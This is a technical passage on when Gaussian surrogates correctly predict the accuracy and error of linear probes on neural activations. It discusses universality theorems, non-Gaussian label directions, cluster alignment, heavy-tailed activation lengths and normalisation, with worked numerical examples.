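The simplest case is a vector of independent coordinates multiplied by Σ^(1/2). Most of the other results concern random features, which are a crude model of a network layer. The layer maps an input x with p coordinates to h = f(Wx), where W is a weight matrix and f is a nonlinear activation function applied to each coordinate. The numbers of examples, input coordinates and features grow in proportion.

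Hu and Lu prove that for random W and Gaussian x, a probe on the features f(Wx) has the same training and test errors as a probe on a₁Wx + a₂z. The vector z is independent Gaussian noise, a₁ is the average of u·f(u) for a standard normal u, and a₂² is the variance of f(u) that the linear part a₁u leaves unexplained. If f is tanh, the linear part accounts for 93 per cent of each feature's variance. The other 7 per cent is a fixed function of the input, but it affects the probe's errors as independent noise would. In simulations with only 200 inputs and 600 examples, the two kinds of features gave very similar errors. One of these simulations used the ReLU function max(u, 0), which the theorem does not cover.

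Random weights are the least realistic part of this model. Goldt and colleagues instead use a fixed W, which may come from training, and bound the distance between the scores and a Gaussian. The bound is small if the probe avoids the leading directions of two matrices computed from W and f, and if the rows of W are not too similar on average. The theorem allows strong dependence within a small group of features, but it covers only one layer. Goldt and colleagues conjecture that the equivalence also holds for deeper networks, and their predictions matched simulations on images from deep generators trained on small photographs.

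Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, update W in a two-layer network by gradient descent, then fit a ridge probe to the trained features using fresh data. Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of small steps, because the rows of W remain nearly orthogonal. In simulations, the formula matched the error for the first 50 steps but could fail with longer training.

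Their result also shows that when the Gaussian equivalence holds, a ridge probe can learn only the linear part of a target that is a nonlinear function of the input. If a ridge probe can learn the nonlinear part from a network's features, the equivalence must fail for that network. Ba and colleagues show that, for some targets, a single step can break the equivalence in this way if its size grows with the square root of the network's width. Transformers compute highly nonlinear functions of text, so the theorem for small steps offers little support for using a Gaussian surrogate on their activations.

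*Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* is closer to probing practice because it treats each class separately. Its result requires the scores to be nearly Gaussian within each class, uniformly over the allowed directions. The label can be the class itself, whereas the results for a single Gaussian require the label to depend on a few linear projections of the activation or the input. The paper proves that the condition on the scores holds for random features of Gaussian mixtures, provided that no single probe weight is too large.

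It also includes a test on more realistic data. A generator trained on pictures of clothing produced images in ten categories, and 1,176 random tanh features were computed from each image. Ridge and logistic probes learned to tell odd-numbered categories from even ones using these features. Their training and test errors were extremely close to those on a mixture of ten Gaussians with matching means and covariances.

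The table lists what each result assumes. A bounded covariance is one whose largest eigenvalue stays below a fixed limit as d grows.

| Result | Activations | Covariance | Activation function | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeed and Montanari | Independent coordinates times Σ^(1/2) | Bounded | None | Bounded slope, or polynomial growth; need not be convex |
| Hu and Lu | f(Wx), random W | Bounded, because W is random | Odd, three bounded derivatives | Convex and smooth, with a strongly convex penalty such as ridge |
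| Goldt and colleagues | f(Wx), given W | Probe avoids the leading directions of two matrices | Smooth, or at least of bounded slope | None, since the theorem is about the scores of a given probe |
| Ba and colleagues | f(Wx), W after a few small gradient steps | Bounded, though one eigenvalue may stand out | Odd, three bounded derivatives | Squared, with a ridge penalty |
| *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures* | f(Wx), random W, x from a Gaussian mixture | Bounded in each class, as are the class means | Average zero on Gaussian input, three bounded derivatives | Bounded slope |

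Both probes matched the Gaussian mixture in the clothing experiment, although the theorem in the last row does not cover that experiment. The images came from a trained generator, not a Gaussian mixture, and the ridge probe's squared loss lacks the bounded slope that the theorem requires.

Saeed and Montanari also prove a case where the activations are far from Gaussian. The features come from linearising a two-layer network around its random starting weights. With p inputs there are on the order of p² features, so all the activations lie on a low-dimensional curved surface inside a much larger space. A Gaussian with the same covariance is not confined to such a surface, yet the errors agree as long as the probe stays within its domain of Gaussianity.

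### Why squared loss needs less

With squared loss, the swapping argument works without the central limit theorem. For ℓ(z, y) = (z − y)²/2, the minimum in step 2 is (y − s)²/(2(1 + γ)), so the expected rise in the loss depends on the score only through the average of (y − s)². Suppose the labels follow a linear model, y = w₀·h plus independent noise of variance σ², and the activations have mean zero. Then

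E(y − s)² = (w₀ − w₋)ᵀΣ(w₀ − w₋) + σ².

The covariance determines this number whatever the distribution of s. The error of ridge regression therefore depends only on the mean and covariance of the activations, as long as γ is nearly the same for every example. This condition can fail, for instance when activation length varies a lot between examples.

The activations with coordinates of +1 and −1 give an extreme example. Let the target be the first coordinate plus noise of variance 0.25, with n = d = 4,096 and λ = 0.25. The covariance is the identity, so the expected squared error is 0.64, the same as in the earlier Gaussian example. But the probe puts a weight of about 0.61 on the first coordinate, and its scores form two overlapping humps centred at 0.61 and −0.61. So the error formula is correct even though the scores are not Gaussian. The simulation by Yaakoubi and colleagues described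 earlier is another such case.

The linear label model matters as much as the loss. Suppose the label is the sign of the first coordinate. In the two-valued data, the label equals that coordinate, so a linear probe can predict it perfectly. If the coordinate were Gaussian, the best linear prediction would leave 36 per cent of the label's variance unexplained, so the Gaussian surrogate would greatly overestimate the probe's error.

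For ridge probes trained on class labels of +1 and −1, the average of (y − s)² depends on the mean and covariance of each class. A surrogate built separately for each class therefore gives the right squared error and signal-to-noise ratio, under the same condition on γ. Converting that ratio into accuracy or AUROC requires the scores to be Gaussian.

### Trained transformers fall outside the theorems

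Several of these assumptions are false for a trained transformer. Its weights are fitted to data, not random. The theorem of Goldt and colleagues allows trained weights, but only for one layer with Gaussian inputs, while a transformer has many layers and takes a sequence of discrete tokens as input. The examples in a probing dataset are also often dependent, as Braun's pairs are.

The surrogate may still give correct answers, because the theorems state sufficient conditions and the simulations with trained image generators agreed with the formulas even where those conditions did not hold. But the case for using a surrogate on a transformer depends on the central limit condition, which a researcher cannot verify before fitting the probe.

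The condition concerns the direction the fit will choose, which depends on the labels and the loss as well as the activations, so it cannot be checked from the activations alone. Checking every direction in advance would not work either. When there are no more examples than coordinates, there is generally a direction along which every training score is exactly +1 or −1, in any chosen pattern. A search for non-Gaussian directions would therefore find extreme ones even in Gaussian data.

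Saeed and Montanari prove that a suitable direction exists in some cases. One case is training without a penalty, when coordinates outnumber examples by a fixed factor and some best-fitting probe has bounded length. Many weight vectors then give the same training scores, and the shortest of them has no large entries, so another best-fitting probe spreads its weight over many coordinates. The proofs also cover convex losses with a ridge penalty when the direction the labels depend on is spread out. But they assume independent coordinates or random features, so applying them requires knowledge of the distribution that nobody has for a transformer.

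The remaining option is to fit the probe and then plot its held-out scores within each class. Bell-shaped histograms support using the AUROC formula for that probe. They are weaker evidence about a probe trained on twice as many examples, because its direction will be different. This makes the check less useful for learning curves, which are meant to predict the accuracy of such probes.

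## Failure when the probe reads a non-Gaussian direction

The central limit argument applies to probes that spread their weight over many coordinates, but training often concentrates weight on whatever separates the classes. If one direction carries the label, the probe's scores are distributed like the activations along that direction. If that distribution isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian surrogate can predict the wrong accuracy, even when every other direction is Gaussian.

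### A signal with two-valued noise

Suppose a property appears in a single coordinate of the activation, with value ys + e. The label y is +1 or −1, s is the strength of the signal, and e is +1 or −1 with equal probability regardless of the label. For example, e could reflect whether a statement contains a negation. The coordinate has variance 1 within each class, so the Gaussian surrogate replaces e with a standard normal variable and predicts accuracy Φ(s) for a threshold at zero.

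With s = 1.2, positive examples sit at 2.2 or 0.2 and negative ones at −0.2 or −2.2. The threshold classifies every example correctly, but the surrogate predicts an accuracy of 0.88. With s = 0.8, positive examples sit at 1.8 or −0.2, and accuracy falls to 0.5, while the surrogate predicts 0.79. Moving the threshold to 1 raises accuracy to 0.75, because all the negative examples then fall on the correct side. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is 0.75, while the surrogate predicts 0.87.

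A real probe also picks up noise from other coordinates. Add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the accuracy becomes

½Φ((s + 1)/0.5) + ½Φ((s − 1)/0.5),

with one term for each value of e. This gives 0.83 for s = 1.2 and 0.67 for s = 0.8. The surrogate now has a noise variance of 1.25 and predicts 0.86 and 0.76. The noise has shrunk both errors, and for s = 1.2 it has also reversed the direction of the error, from too pessimistic to too optimistic. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, e accounts for only a fifth of the variance within each class, and the surrogate is off by about 0.002.

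In a probing experiment, the noise depends on the number of labelled examples. A difference-of-means probe gives the signal coordinate a weight of about s, and estimation errors in the other coordinates add d/n to the variance of the score. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of √(d/n)/s relative to the signal coordinate. The table compares the real accuracy with the surrogate's prediction at this noise level, for d = 4,096 and a threshold of zero.

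| Examples n | s = 1.2, real | s = 1.2, surrogate | s = 0.8, real | s = 0.8, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 40,960 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 409,600 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

With 512 examples the surrogate is almost exactly right, because estimation noise hides the shape of e. Its predictions get worse as the number of examples grows. For s = 0.8 it even gets the direction of the trend wrong. The real accuracy peaks at about 0.69 near 9,000 examples and then falls, because the noise had been pushing some of the positive examples at −0.2 over the threshold. At 40,960 examples the surrogate overestimates the accuracy by 0.12, an error that a researcher who checked it only at 512 examples would miss.

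### Which parts of the activation have to be Gaussian

In the worked case, only the coordinate that carried the label had to be Gaussian. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, prove that this holds for a broad class of models. They write the activation as a sum over d factors,

h = Σ (ysₖ + eₖ)vₖ.

Each factor has a fixed direction vₖ and independent noise eₖ, which has a symmetric distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A few informative factors have a positive signal sₖ, and the rest have sₖ = 0 and contribute only noise. If every eₖ is Gaussian, the model reduces to two Gaussian classes with a common covariance.

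Mai and Liao analyse probes with a smooth convex loss and a ridge penalty in the proportional regime. They prove that the score of a new example behaves like

ym + σg + Σ ψₖeₖ,

where g is a standard normal variable and the sum runs over the informative factors only. The constants m, σ and ψₖ solve a small set of equations. The probe spreads its weight thinly over the thousands of uninformative factors, so their combined contribution is the Gaussian term σg whatever their individual distributions. Each informative factor keeps a weight ψₖ that doesn't shrink as d grows, so the shape of its noise survives in the score.

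This formula implies that a Gaussian surrogate built class by class gives the right training and test accuracy if the noise in every informative factor is Gaussian. Mai and Liao illustrate this with 200 coordinates, 600 training examples and one informative factor. The histogram of scores looked like the one for Gaussian classes when the 199 uninformative factors had uniform noise, but not when only the informative factor did.

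They state the condition as "if and only if", which is true of the scores but slightly too strong for the accuracy. Their proof of "only if" shows that the scores are not Gaussian, but non-Gaussian scores can still produce the Gaussian accuracy by coincidence. In the table, the surrogate for s = 1.2 is too high at 4,096 examples and too low at 40,960, so the predicted and experimental curves must cross in between. A single match between prediction and experiment is therefore weak evidence for equivalence.

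This condition is more useful than the one in the universality theorems, which concerns the direction the fit will choose, because a researcher could in principle check the informative factors before fitting anything. But the model assumes independent factors, informative directions orthogonal to the others, and covariance eigenvalues that all stay within fixed bounds. Transformer activations fit the last assumption poorly because their variances are very unequal.

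### What squared loss does and does not rescue

Squared loss is again an exception, but only a partial one. Its slope is linear in the score, so the equations for m, σ and ψₖ involve only means and variances. Mai and Liao prove that a least-squares probe trained on the surrogate is as accurate on a real test set as one trained on the real data.

The Gaussian formula for that accuracy can still be wrong, as the table above shows for the difference of means (the limit of the ridge probe for a large penalty). The formula predicts the probe's direction correctly at every n, but not its accuracy at large n. The fix is to take the constants from the covariance formulas and use the real distribution of eₖ instead of a Gaussian one, as the two-term formula for the worked case does.

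Squared loss can also miss a better probe because it ignores the shape of the noise. Take two uncorrelated informative coordinates. The first has a signal of 1.5 and two-valued noise e = ±1, and the second has a signal of 0.5 and Gaussian noise. With unlimited data, least squares finds the Fisher direction (1.5, 0.5). When e = −1, the score of a positive example is 1 + 0.5z, with z standard normal, which is below zero 2.3 per cent of the time. The overall accuracy is 0.989. A probe that reads only the first coordinate is never wrong, because that coordinate is at least 0.5 for every positive example. Unpenalised logistic regression converges to this probe. The Fisher direction is less accurate even though it has the higher signal-to-noise ratio, 3.16 against 3.

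Mai and Liao found the same effect in a simulation with 800 examples and 200 coordinates. When one of two informative factors had two-valued noise, logistic regression was more accurate than squared loss even at the best penalty for squared loss. When that factor's noise was Gaussian, logistic regression had no advantage.

They also tested the theory on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing photographs, with 512 training images and the leading principal components as estimates of the informative factors. For coats and sandals, these components had very asymmetric distributions, and accuracy on real images was far from accuracy on surrogate data for all three losses (least-squares, logistic and squared hinge). With the least-squares loss, the classifier trained on surrogate data still did about as well on real images as the one trained on real images, but with the other two losses the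 two classifiers performed differently. For dresses and sneakers, the components were closer to Gaussian, the accuracies on real and surrogate data were much closer, and the choice of loss made little difference.

These results are consistent with the earlier clothing experiment, where the Gaussian mixture worked well. That experiment passed artificial images through random features, which mix all the pixels together, while Mai and Liao trained on the photographs themselves. As in their setup, a probe on a residual stream reads the vector directly, without a random layer in between.

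### The score of a fitted probe

Yaakoubi and colleagues drop the assumption of independent factors. Their formula for the score of a new activation h is

w·h ≈ μ*·h + α*z,

where μ* is the average of the fitted direction over many training sets and z is an independent standard normal variable. The number α*² is the score variance that comes from the scatter of the fitted direction around its average. A sum of two independent variables is Gaussian only if both are, so the score is Gaussian exactly when μ*·h is. The same holds within each class.

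For the difference-of-means probe in the worked case, μ* has a single non-zero entry, s, and α*² is d/n. The formula separates these two quantities, which together produced the results in the table. Collecting more data reduces α*, so the shape of the distribution of μ*·h has more effect on the probe's output.

The formula requires the activations to satisfy a concentration condition, under which smooth functions of an activation and its label vary little. Smooth transformations of Gaussian vectors satisfy this condition, so it covers many distributions with dependent coordinates. However, the result depends on a comparison principle that Yaakoubi and colleagues only conjecture. The principle extends the theorem that Deng and colleagues used for Gaussian data by replacing one of the two Gaussian vectors with a real activation. The formula for the score also assumes that the fitted direction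 is Gaussian, which is the third meaning of universality described earlier.

Two results still support the formula. For linear factor mixtures, it reduces to the equations that Mai and Liao derived without the conjecture. It also agrees with experiments on MNIST handwritten digits, in which Yaakoubi and colleagues trained a classifier on raw pixels to separate the digits 3 and 6 from the digits 4 and 7. The histogram of scores was clearly not Gaussian, and the formula matched it closely. The formula also predicted the test performance accurately, whereas assuming Gaussian scores gave the wrong answer, as did training on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. The scores may well be non-Gaussian because each class merges two different digits and so produces two clusters of scores, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

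The earlier simulation with two-humped coordinates is weaker evidence for the formula. The surrogate failed there once the loss included some absolute error, but absolute error has a kink at zero, which violates the theory's smoothness conditions.

Suppose h is the sum of a structured part and independent Gaussian noise with covariance C, where the structured part lies in a low-dimensional subspace and carries all the information about the label. Then any non-Gaussian shape in the score comes from the structured part. For a ridge probe and two classes with means m and −m, the average direction μ* is proportional to (λ + νC)⁻¹m, where ν comes from the same equations as α*. A researcher then needs the distribution of only one number, the projection of the structured part on μ*, and can treat everything else as Gaussian.

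### Gaussian inputs and a label that depends on one direction

The data in all these examples were non-Gaussian. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the surrogate can also fail for features computed from Gaussian inputs. Wen and colleagues study random features f(Wx), where x has p independent standard normal coordinates. Hu and Lu proved equivalence when the number of examples n and the number of features d grow in proportion to p. Wen and colleagues let both grow in proportion to p², which gives the probe enough features and examples to learn quadratic functions of the input.

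The failure is easiest to derive when the features are all the quadratic terms, which are xᵢxⱼ for each pair of inputs and (xᵢ² − 1)/√2 for each input. With 90 inputs there are 4,095 such features, about the number of coordinates in Llama 2-7B's residual stream.

1. Every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. The Gaussian surrogate is therefore a vector of independent standard normal numbers.
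2. A linear probe on these features is a quadratic function of the input. Its score can be written as (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2, where B is a symmetric matrix containing the weights and tr B is the sum of its diagonal entries.
3. Let the target depend on one direction u of unit length, through ((u·x)² − 1)/√2. This is also a linear function of the features, with a weight vector w₀ of length 1 whose matrix is uuᵀ.
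4. Fit a ridge probe. Its weight vector is αw₀ + w⊥, where w⊥ is orthogonal to w₀ and the matrix of w⊥ has no large eigenvalue.
5. The score from w⊥ is a sum of terms bᵢ(gᵢ² − 1)/√2, where the bᵢ are the eigenvalues of its matrix and the gᵢ are independent standard normals. All the bᵢ are small, so the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian, with variance |w⊥|².
6. The score from αw₀ is α(G² − 1)/√2, where G = u·x is standard normal. This is a shifted chi-squared variable, and it stays one however large p becomes, because it is a single term with nothing to average it out.

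The chi-squared term is strongly skewed. It is never below −0.71α and is positive only 32 per cent of the time, while its Gaussian surrogate is positive half the time. The two have the same mean and variance, so the substitution doesn't change the mean squared error, but it does change other measures. For example, if |w⊥| is half of α, the score and the target have opposite signs in 16.8 per cent of cases, while the surrogate predicts 14.8 per cent.

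A target that depends evenly on many directions causes no such problem. Its matrix has only small eigenvalues, so the central limit theorem applies to the whole score and the surrogate is right for any loss. Wen and colleagues simulated both kinds of target with 50 inputs and 1,250 examples, and the two had identical surrogates. The surrogate predicted the test error for the target spread over many directions with either squared or hinge training loss, and with either squared error or misclassification rate as the test loss. It was correct for the target that depended on one direction only when both losses were squared.

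The surrogate's prediction of when a linear probe can fit every training label was also visibly wrong in simulations with 50 inputs and 1,125 examples, where the labels depended on one direction. The seventh prediction in the earlier list, the separability threshold for logistic probes, is therefore unreliable for labels of this kind. For purely random labels, the threshold was still one feature for every two examples.

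### The conditional Gaussian model

Wen and colleagues repair the prediction by leaving the one problematic direction as it is and making only the rest Gaussian. In the quadratic example, their conditional Gaussian model replaces the features with

((G² − 1)/√2)w₀ + (g minus its component along w₀),

where G is the real value of u·x and g is an independent vector of standard normals. The mean and covariance are the same as before. Taking the inner product with the fitted probe αw₀ + w⊥ gives α(G² − 1)/√2 plus a Gaussian variable with variance |w⊥|², which is exactly the distribution derived in steps 5 and 6. The model therefore predicts the correct 16.8 per cent of sign errors.

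The conditional model also works for training losses other than squared loss. With these losses, skewness affects the fit, so α and w⊥ differ from the values the surrogate would give. The conditional model reproduces this difference because its training data have the same skewness. Its equations remain solvable because only a few scalar quantities are non-Gaussian. For random features and labels that depend on k directions, the model keeps the projections of the input onto those directions and adds k(k + 1)/2 quadratic terms in them. Its prediction of the separability threshold agreed closely with simulations.

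Unlike the formula of Yaakoubi and colleagues, this result has a full proof, but only under narrow conditions. The inputs are Gaussian, the weights W are random, and the activation function is a polynomial whose linear part shrinks as p grows. The training loss must be convex and smooth, with a ridge penalty added. The test-error theorem also requires a curvature condition that logistic loss meets only after a slight modification.

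Using the model also requires knowing which directions the label depends on. A researcher chooses these directions in a simulation, but would have to estimate them from a transformer's activations, possibly using the same few hundred examples that train the probe.

### Clusters that line up with the target

A single Gaussian fitted to all the activations can also mispredict a probe's errors when the activations form clusters. Pesce and colleagues analyse data with several Gaussian clusters and a target that depends on a projection w₀·h. If w₀ is uncorrelated with the cluster means and the clusters share a covariance, they find that a single Gaussian with that covariance gives the right training and test errors for a symmetric loss with a ridge penalty. The prediction generally fails when w₀ lines up with the cluster means. In simulations with 600 examples, 500 coordinates and two clusters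 at opposite means, even a slight alignment shifted the training error away from the Gaussian prediction for both ridge and logistic regression.

For ridge regression with a linear target, the Gaussian prediction fails because it uses the wrong covariance, not because the data are non-Gaussian. Pesce and colleagues compare the clusters with a Gaussian that has the covariance of one cluster, which leaves out the variance between clusters. If the clusters are centered at v and −v and each has identity covariance, the overall covariance is I + vvᵀ. Using this matrix in the earlier ridge formula reproduces their correction exactly. In the example with n = d = 4,096, λ = 0.25 and noise variance 0.25, if the target direction runs along v and |v| = 2, the single-cluster covariance gives an expected squared error of 0.64, while the overall covariance gives the correct value, 0.50.

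Pesce and colleagues find that the discrepancy vanishes when there are more examples than coordinates and the penalty goes to zero. This follows from the same formula, because the effective penalty κ is then zero and removes none of the signal, whatever the covariance.

Binary labels are harder for a Gaussian model to handle. When the label is the sign of w₀·h plus noise and w₀ lines up with the cluster means, the distribution of w₀·h can have two peaks. A single Gaussian with the right overall covariance then puts too many examples near the class boundary. A mixture with one Gaussian per cluster fixes this if the researcher knows the clusters.

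Pesce and colleagues also ran tests on real images. They passed pictures from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 through random features and generated labels from a randomly drawn direction, and the Gaussian formulas predicted the errors well. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to any fixed set of cluster means, so this setup avoids the alignment that causes the failure. When they used raw CIFAR-10 pixels, still with random targets, the training error matched the prediction but the test error did not, which they attribute to clusters with different covariances. Agreement on random targets is therefore weak evidence that the formulas will work for a concept probe, whose labels are chosen because they correspond to structure in the text.

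### Probes for binary and categorical concepts

None of these experiments used a transformer, so what they imply for concept probes is inference.

A concept that is either present or absent need not make the prediction fail, because a surrogate with one Gaussian per class accounts for it. The prediction can fail when a second discrete attribute varies within the classes and shifts the activation along the probe's direction. Negation, topic, language and prompt template could all serve as e in the worked case. Broad classes carry the same risk, since a class of "harmful requests" that combines weapons, fraud and self-harm resembles the MNIST task with two digits in each class. Marks and Tegmark's cluster of statements ending in "China" is a real example of discrete structure in activations.

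Such an attribute matters less if the activation also represents it elsewhere. A Fisher or lightly penalised ridge probe can then subtract it, as it would any correlated noise, while a difference-of-means probe leaves it in the score. Difference-of-means probes may therefore be more prone to this failure, even though their error formula is the simplest. With few examples, the other probes can't estimate the correction well and lose much of this advantage.

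The error depends on the share of the score's variance within each class that comes from the discrete attribute. For the two signal strengths in the worked case, the surrogate's accuracy is off by 0.03 and 0.09 when the share is four fifths, by about 0.02 for both when it is a half, and by about 0.002 when it is a fifth. A histogram of scores shows two humps only when the share is above a half, so a single smooth peak rules out the largest errors in this example, but not an error of 0.02. Ying and colleagues found mostly Gaussian scores, which suggests that strongly two-humped scores are not typical.

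If the researcher has labels for the second attribute, they can easily correct the prediction. They measure the mean and variance of the held-out scores for each combination of class and attribute, apply the Gaussian formula to each combination, and average the resulting accuracies, weighting each by how common the combination is. This is a simple form of the conditional Gaussian model. It also predicts accuracy when the mix of attributes changes, for instance when a probe trained on few negated statements is tested on many.

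Predicting a learning curve takes more care, because the discrete share of the variance grows as more training data reduces estimation noise. A Gaussian prediction that fits well at a few hundred examples may therefore fail at tens of thousands. Based on the worked case, the best scores to check are probably those of the probe trained on the most data, where any non-Gaussian shape is easiest to see.

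## Heavy tails, varying activation length and alarm thresholds

In the failures described so far, a few directions were non-Gaussian and the rest averaged out. Activations can also be non-Gaussian in every direction, and then spreading a probe's weight over thousands of coordinates doesn't make its output any closer to Gaussian.

### When all coordinates share one scale

The random-length model writes an activation as h = r·g, where g is a Gaussian vector with covariance Σ and r is a positive random number drawn independently for each example. If r² averages 1, h also has covariance Σ. For any direction w, the score is w·h = r(w·g), a Gaussian variable times r. Adding coordinates doesn't bring the score closer to Gaussian, because each one contains the same factor r. Mai and Liao note that the central limit argument works only conditionally on the scale. Scores are Gaussian among examples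 with the same r, but combining examples with different r mixes narrow and wide Gaussians, which gives the scores heavy tails.

A standard example is the Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. It results when r² equals 3 divided by the sum of five squared standard normal numbers.

r can be estimated from the length of the activation but not from the covariance matrix. If Σ is the identity and d = 4,096, then |g|²/d has mean 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.022, so |h|²/d is almost exactly r². In the Student-t example, |h|²/d ranges from 0.27 at the 5th percentile to 2.6 at the 95th.

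El Karoui (2009), in *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices*, recommends plotting histograms of the vectors' lengths, divided by √d, and of the angles between them before applying standard high-dimensional formulas. A random scale r can show up only in the lengths, because it cancels from the angles.

When variances are unequal, the right baseline for this comparison is the relative standard deviation of a Gaussian vector's squared length, √(2tr(Σ²))/tr(Σ). For the earlier covariance with 96 strong directions and 4,000 weak ones, this is 14 per cent even without any random scale. One very large coordinate can also dominate the length, so the check is worth repeating without such coordinates. Passing the check does not prove that scores are Gaussian, because activations whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 also have the same length.

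### Regression with varying length

The earlier argument for squared loss used only the covariance, but it assumed that γ, which measures how easily a refit can move an example's score, was nearly the same for every example. In the random-length model, γ = r²δ, where δ is the same for all examples. Refitting moves a score a fraction γ/(1 + γ) of the way to its target, so the probe fits long activations more closely than short ones.

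For least squares with more examples than coordinates, these fractions must average d/n. This condition determines δ:

average of r²δ/(1 + r²δ) = d/n.

The expected squared error beyond the noise is then σ²δ. If r is always 1, this is the earlier formula, σ²(d/n)/(1 − d/n). Otherwise δ is larger, so the Gaussian surrogate underestimates the error.

Suppose n = 8,192, d = 4,096 and σ² = 0.25, and r² is 1.8 for half the activations and 0.2 for the other half. The equation gives δ = 1.67. The probe moves the scores of long activations 75 per cent of the way to their targets and those of short ones 25 per cent. The error is 0.42, while the surrogate predicts 0.25.

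Noureddine El Karoui developed much of this theory. *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (2013) proves error formulas for activations whose coordinates are independent but not necessarily Gaussian. *On the impact of predictor geometry* (2018) extends the analysis to activations with random lengths. According to Mai and Liao's summary of the ridge result, the error depends on the distribution of r but not on the distribution of the individual coordinates before scaling.

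*Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) summarises an exact result for unpenalised regression with any convex loss. The error in the fitted weights equals a random size times Σ^(−1/2)u, where u is a uniformly random direction independent of the size. Only the size depends on the scale distribution. Each fitted weight is therefore close to Gaussian in high dimensions, so universality holds for the fitted direction. The other two kinds of universality fail, because the scores are not Gaussian and the surrogate gives the wrong error.

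*High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues, 2024) adds penalties and allows activations to have infinite variance. Its formulas come from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, but they agree well with simulations in 1,000 dimensions. Three of its findings matter for probes with numerical targets.

- **Loss.** Huber loss is squared for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of outliers. With heavy-tailed activations or label noise, it was not enough to tune the point where the loss becomes linear. Tuning the ridge penalty as well brought the error to the lowest achievable level, or very close to it. Squared loss did worse even with its best penalty.
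- **Learning rate.** When n is large compared with d, the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n as long as the activations have finite variance. With squared loss, the leading term depends on r only through its mean square. The surrogate's mistake therefore shrinks as data accumulate, unlike in the two-valued example of the previous section.
- **Infinite variance.** The error in the weights then falls faster than 1/n. A very long activation makes the signal w₀·h large without enlarging the label noise, so a few such examples pin down the weights. The mean squared prediction error is still infinite, because new activations can be arbitrarily long.

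Another test used real data, the daily returns of 858 stocks over 2,519 days, with artificial targets from a linear model. The Gaussian formula predicted the ridge error poorly. A random-length model with the measured tail exponent did much better, even though it ignored the correlations between stocks. Language-model activations may differ from stock returns, but the experiment suggests that one extra measured quantity can correct much of the error in the Gaussian prediction.

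### Classification with varying length

Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023), in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, study two classes with h = ym + rz, where z is standard Gaussian noise. The random scale now multiplies the noise but not the class mean, so long activations are the least informative ones. A probe with direction w has accuracy

average over r of Φ(w·m/(r|w|)),

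which depends on the whole distribution of r.

For the difference-of-means probe, the Gaussian prediction of the signal-to-noise ratio still holds, because averaging y·h gives noise of variance 1/n per coordinate for any r with mean square 1. Only the conversion from this ratio to accuracy changes. In the running example with |m| = 2, d = 4,096 and n = 512, the surrogate predicts an accuracy of 0.88, and the Student-t noise gives 0.90. Heavy tails help here because a few very long activations account for much of the variance, so most of the others are closer to their class mean. Above an accuracy of about 0.97, heavy tails lower accuracy instead, because the remaining mistakes come from the tail.

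Adomaityte and colleagues found the same benefit for fitted probes. With squared or logistic loss and a small penalty, test error was lower for heavy-tailed classes than for Gaussian classes with the same covariance.

For two balanced Gaussian classes with identity noise, a larger ridge penalty was always better, but with heavy tails, Adomaityte and colleagues found a finite best penalty that varied with n/d. This follows from the fractions γ/(1 + γ). Ridge regression builds w as a sum of training activations weighted by their residuals, and fitting shrinks each residual by a factor of 1/(1 + r²δ). A moderate penalty therefore gives long, noisy activations less weight, while a very large one drives δ to zero and weights all activations equally.

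A researcher can make this correction directly by weighting each example's y·h by 1/r², which gives the least noisy weighted average. When noise dominates the length of h, |h|²/d is a good estimate of r². In the Student-t example, this weighting reduces the estimation noise as much as having 1.67 times as many labels would, and raises accuracy at n = 512 from 0.90 to 0.93.

If the variance is infinite, the signal-to-noise ratio can't predict a probe's accuracy. Suppose the class means along the probe direction are 2 and −2 and the noise is standard Cauchy, which has infinite variance. The ratio is zero, so the Gaussian formula predicts an accuracy of 0.5, but the actual accuracy is 0.85. The direction is also harder to find, because the plain class average does not converge as n grows. In simulations by Adomaityte and colleagues, mixing infinite-variance noise into Gaussian classes raised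 the test error for both losses.

The separability threshold for logistic regression also depends on r. Dividing an activation by r does not change which side of a boundary through the origin it lies on, so the earlier formula holds with |m|/r in place of |m| and an average over r. With the covariance fixed, data with heavier tails stayed separable up to a larger number of examples. For balanced random labels, the threshold is d/n = 1/2 regardless of m and the scale distribution.

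### What normalisation does to length

Transformers contain a normalization step that removes most differences in length between activation vectors. RMSNorm, used in the Llama models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first. In most current models, each sublayer normalizes only its own copy of the residual stream, so the stream itself keeps its length. A probe on the raw stream is therefore affected by differences in scale that the next sublayer largely discards.

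Dividing by the root mean square puts all activations on a sphere of radius √d. El Karoui's 2009 paper shows that vectors distributed uniformly on such a sphere satisfy the concentration condition that fails when lengths vary randomly. They still satisfy it after a linear map, such as the learned gains, if no direction becomes too dominant.

Whether normalising before probing solves the problem depends on what r multiplies.

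- **The whole activation.** If h = r(ym + z), normalising cancels r and leaves two classes that are almost exactly Gaussian. The formulas from the earlier sections then apply.
- **Only the noise.** If h = ym + rz, normalising gives approximately ym/r + z. The noise is Gaussian, but the distance between the classes now varies from example to example. Normalising still improves the difference-of-means probe, from 0.90 to 0.92 in the Student-t example, but the surrogate is not exact.
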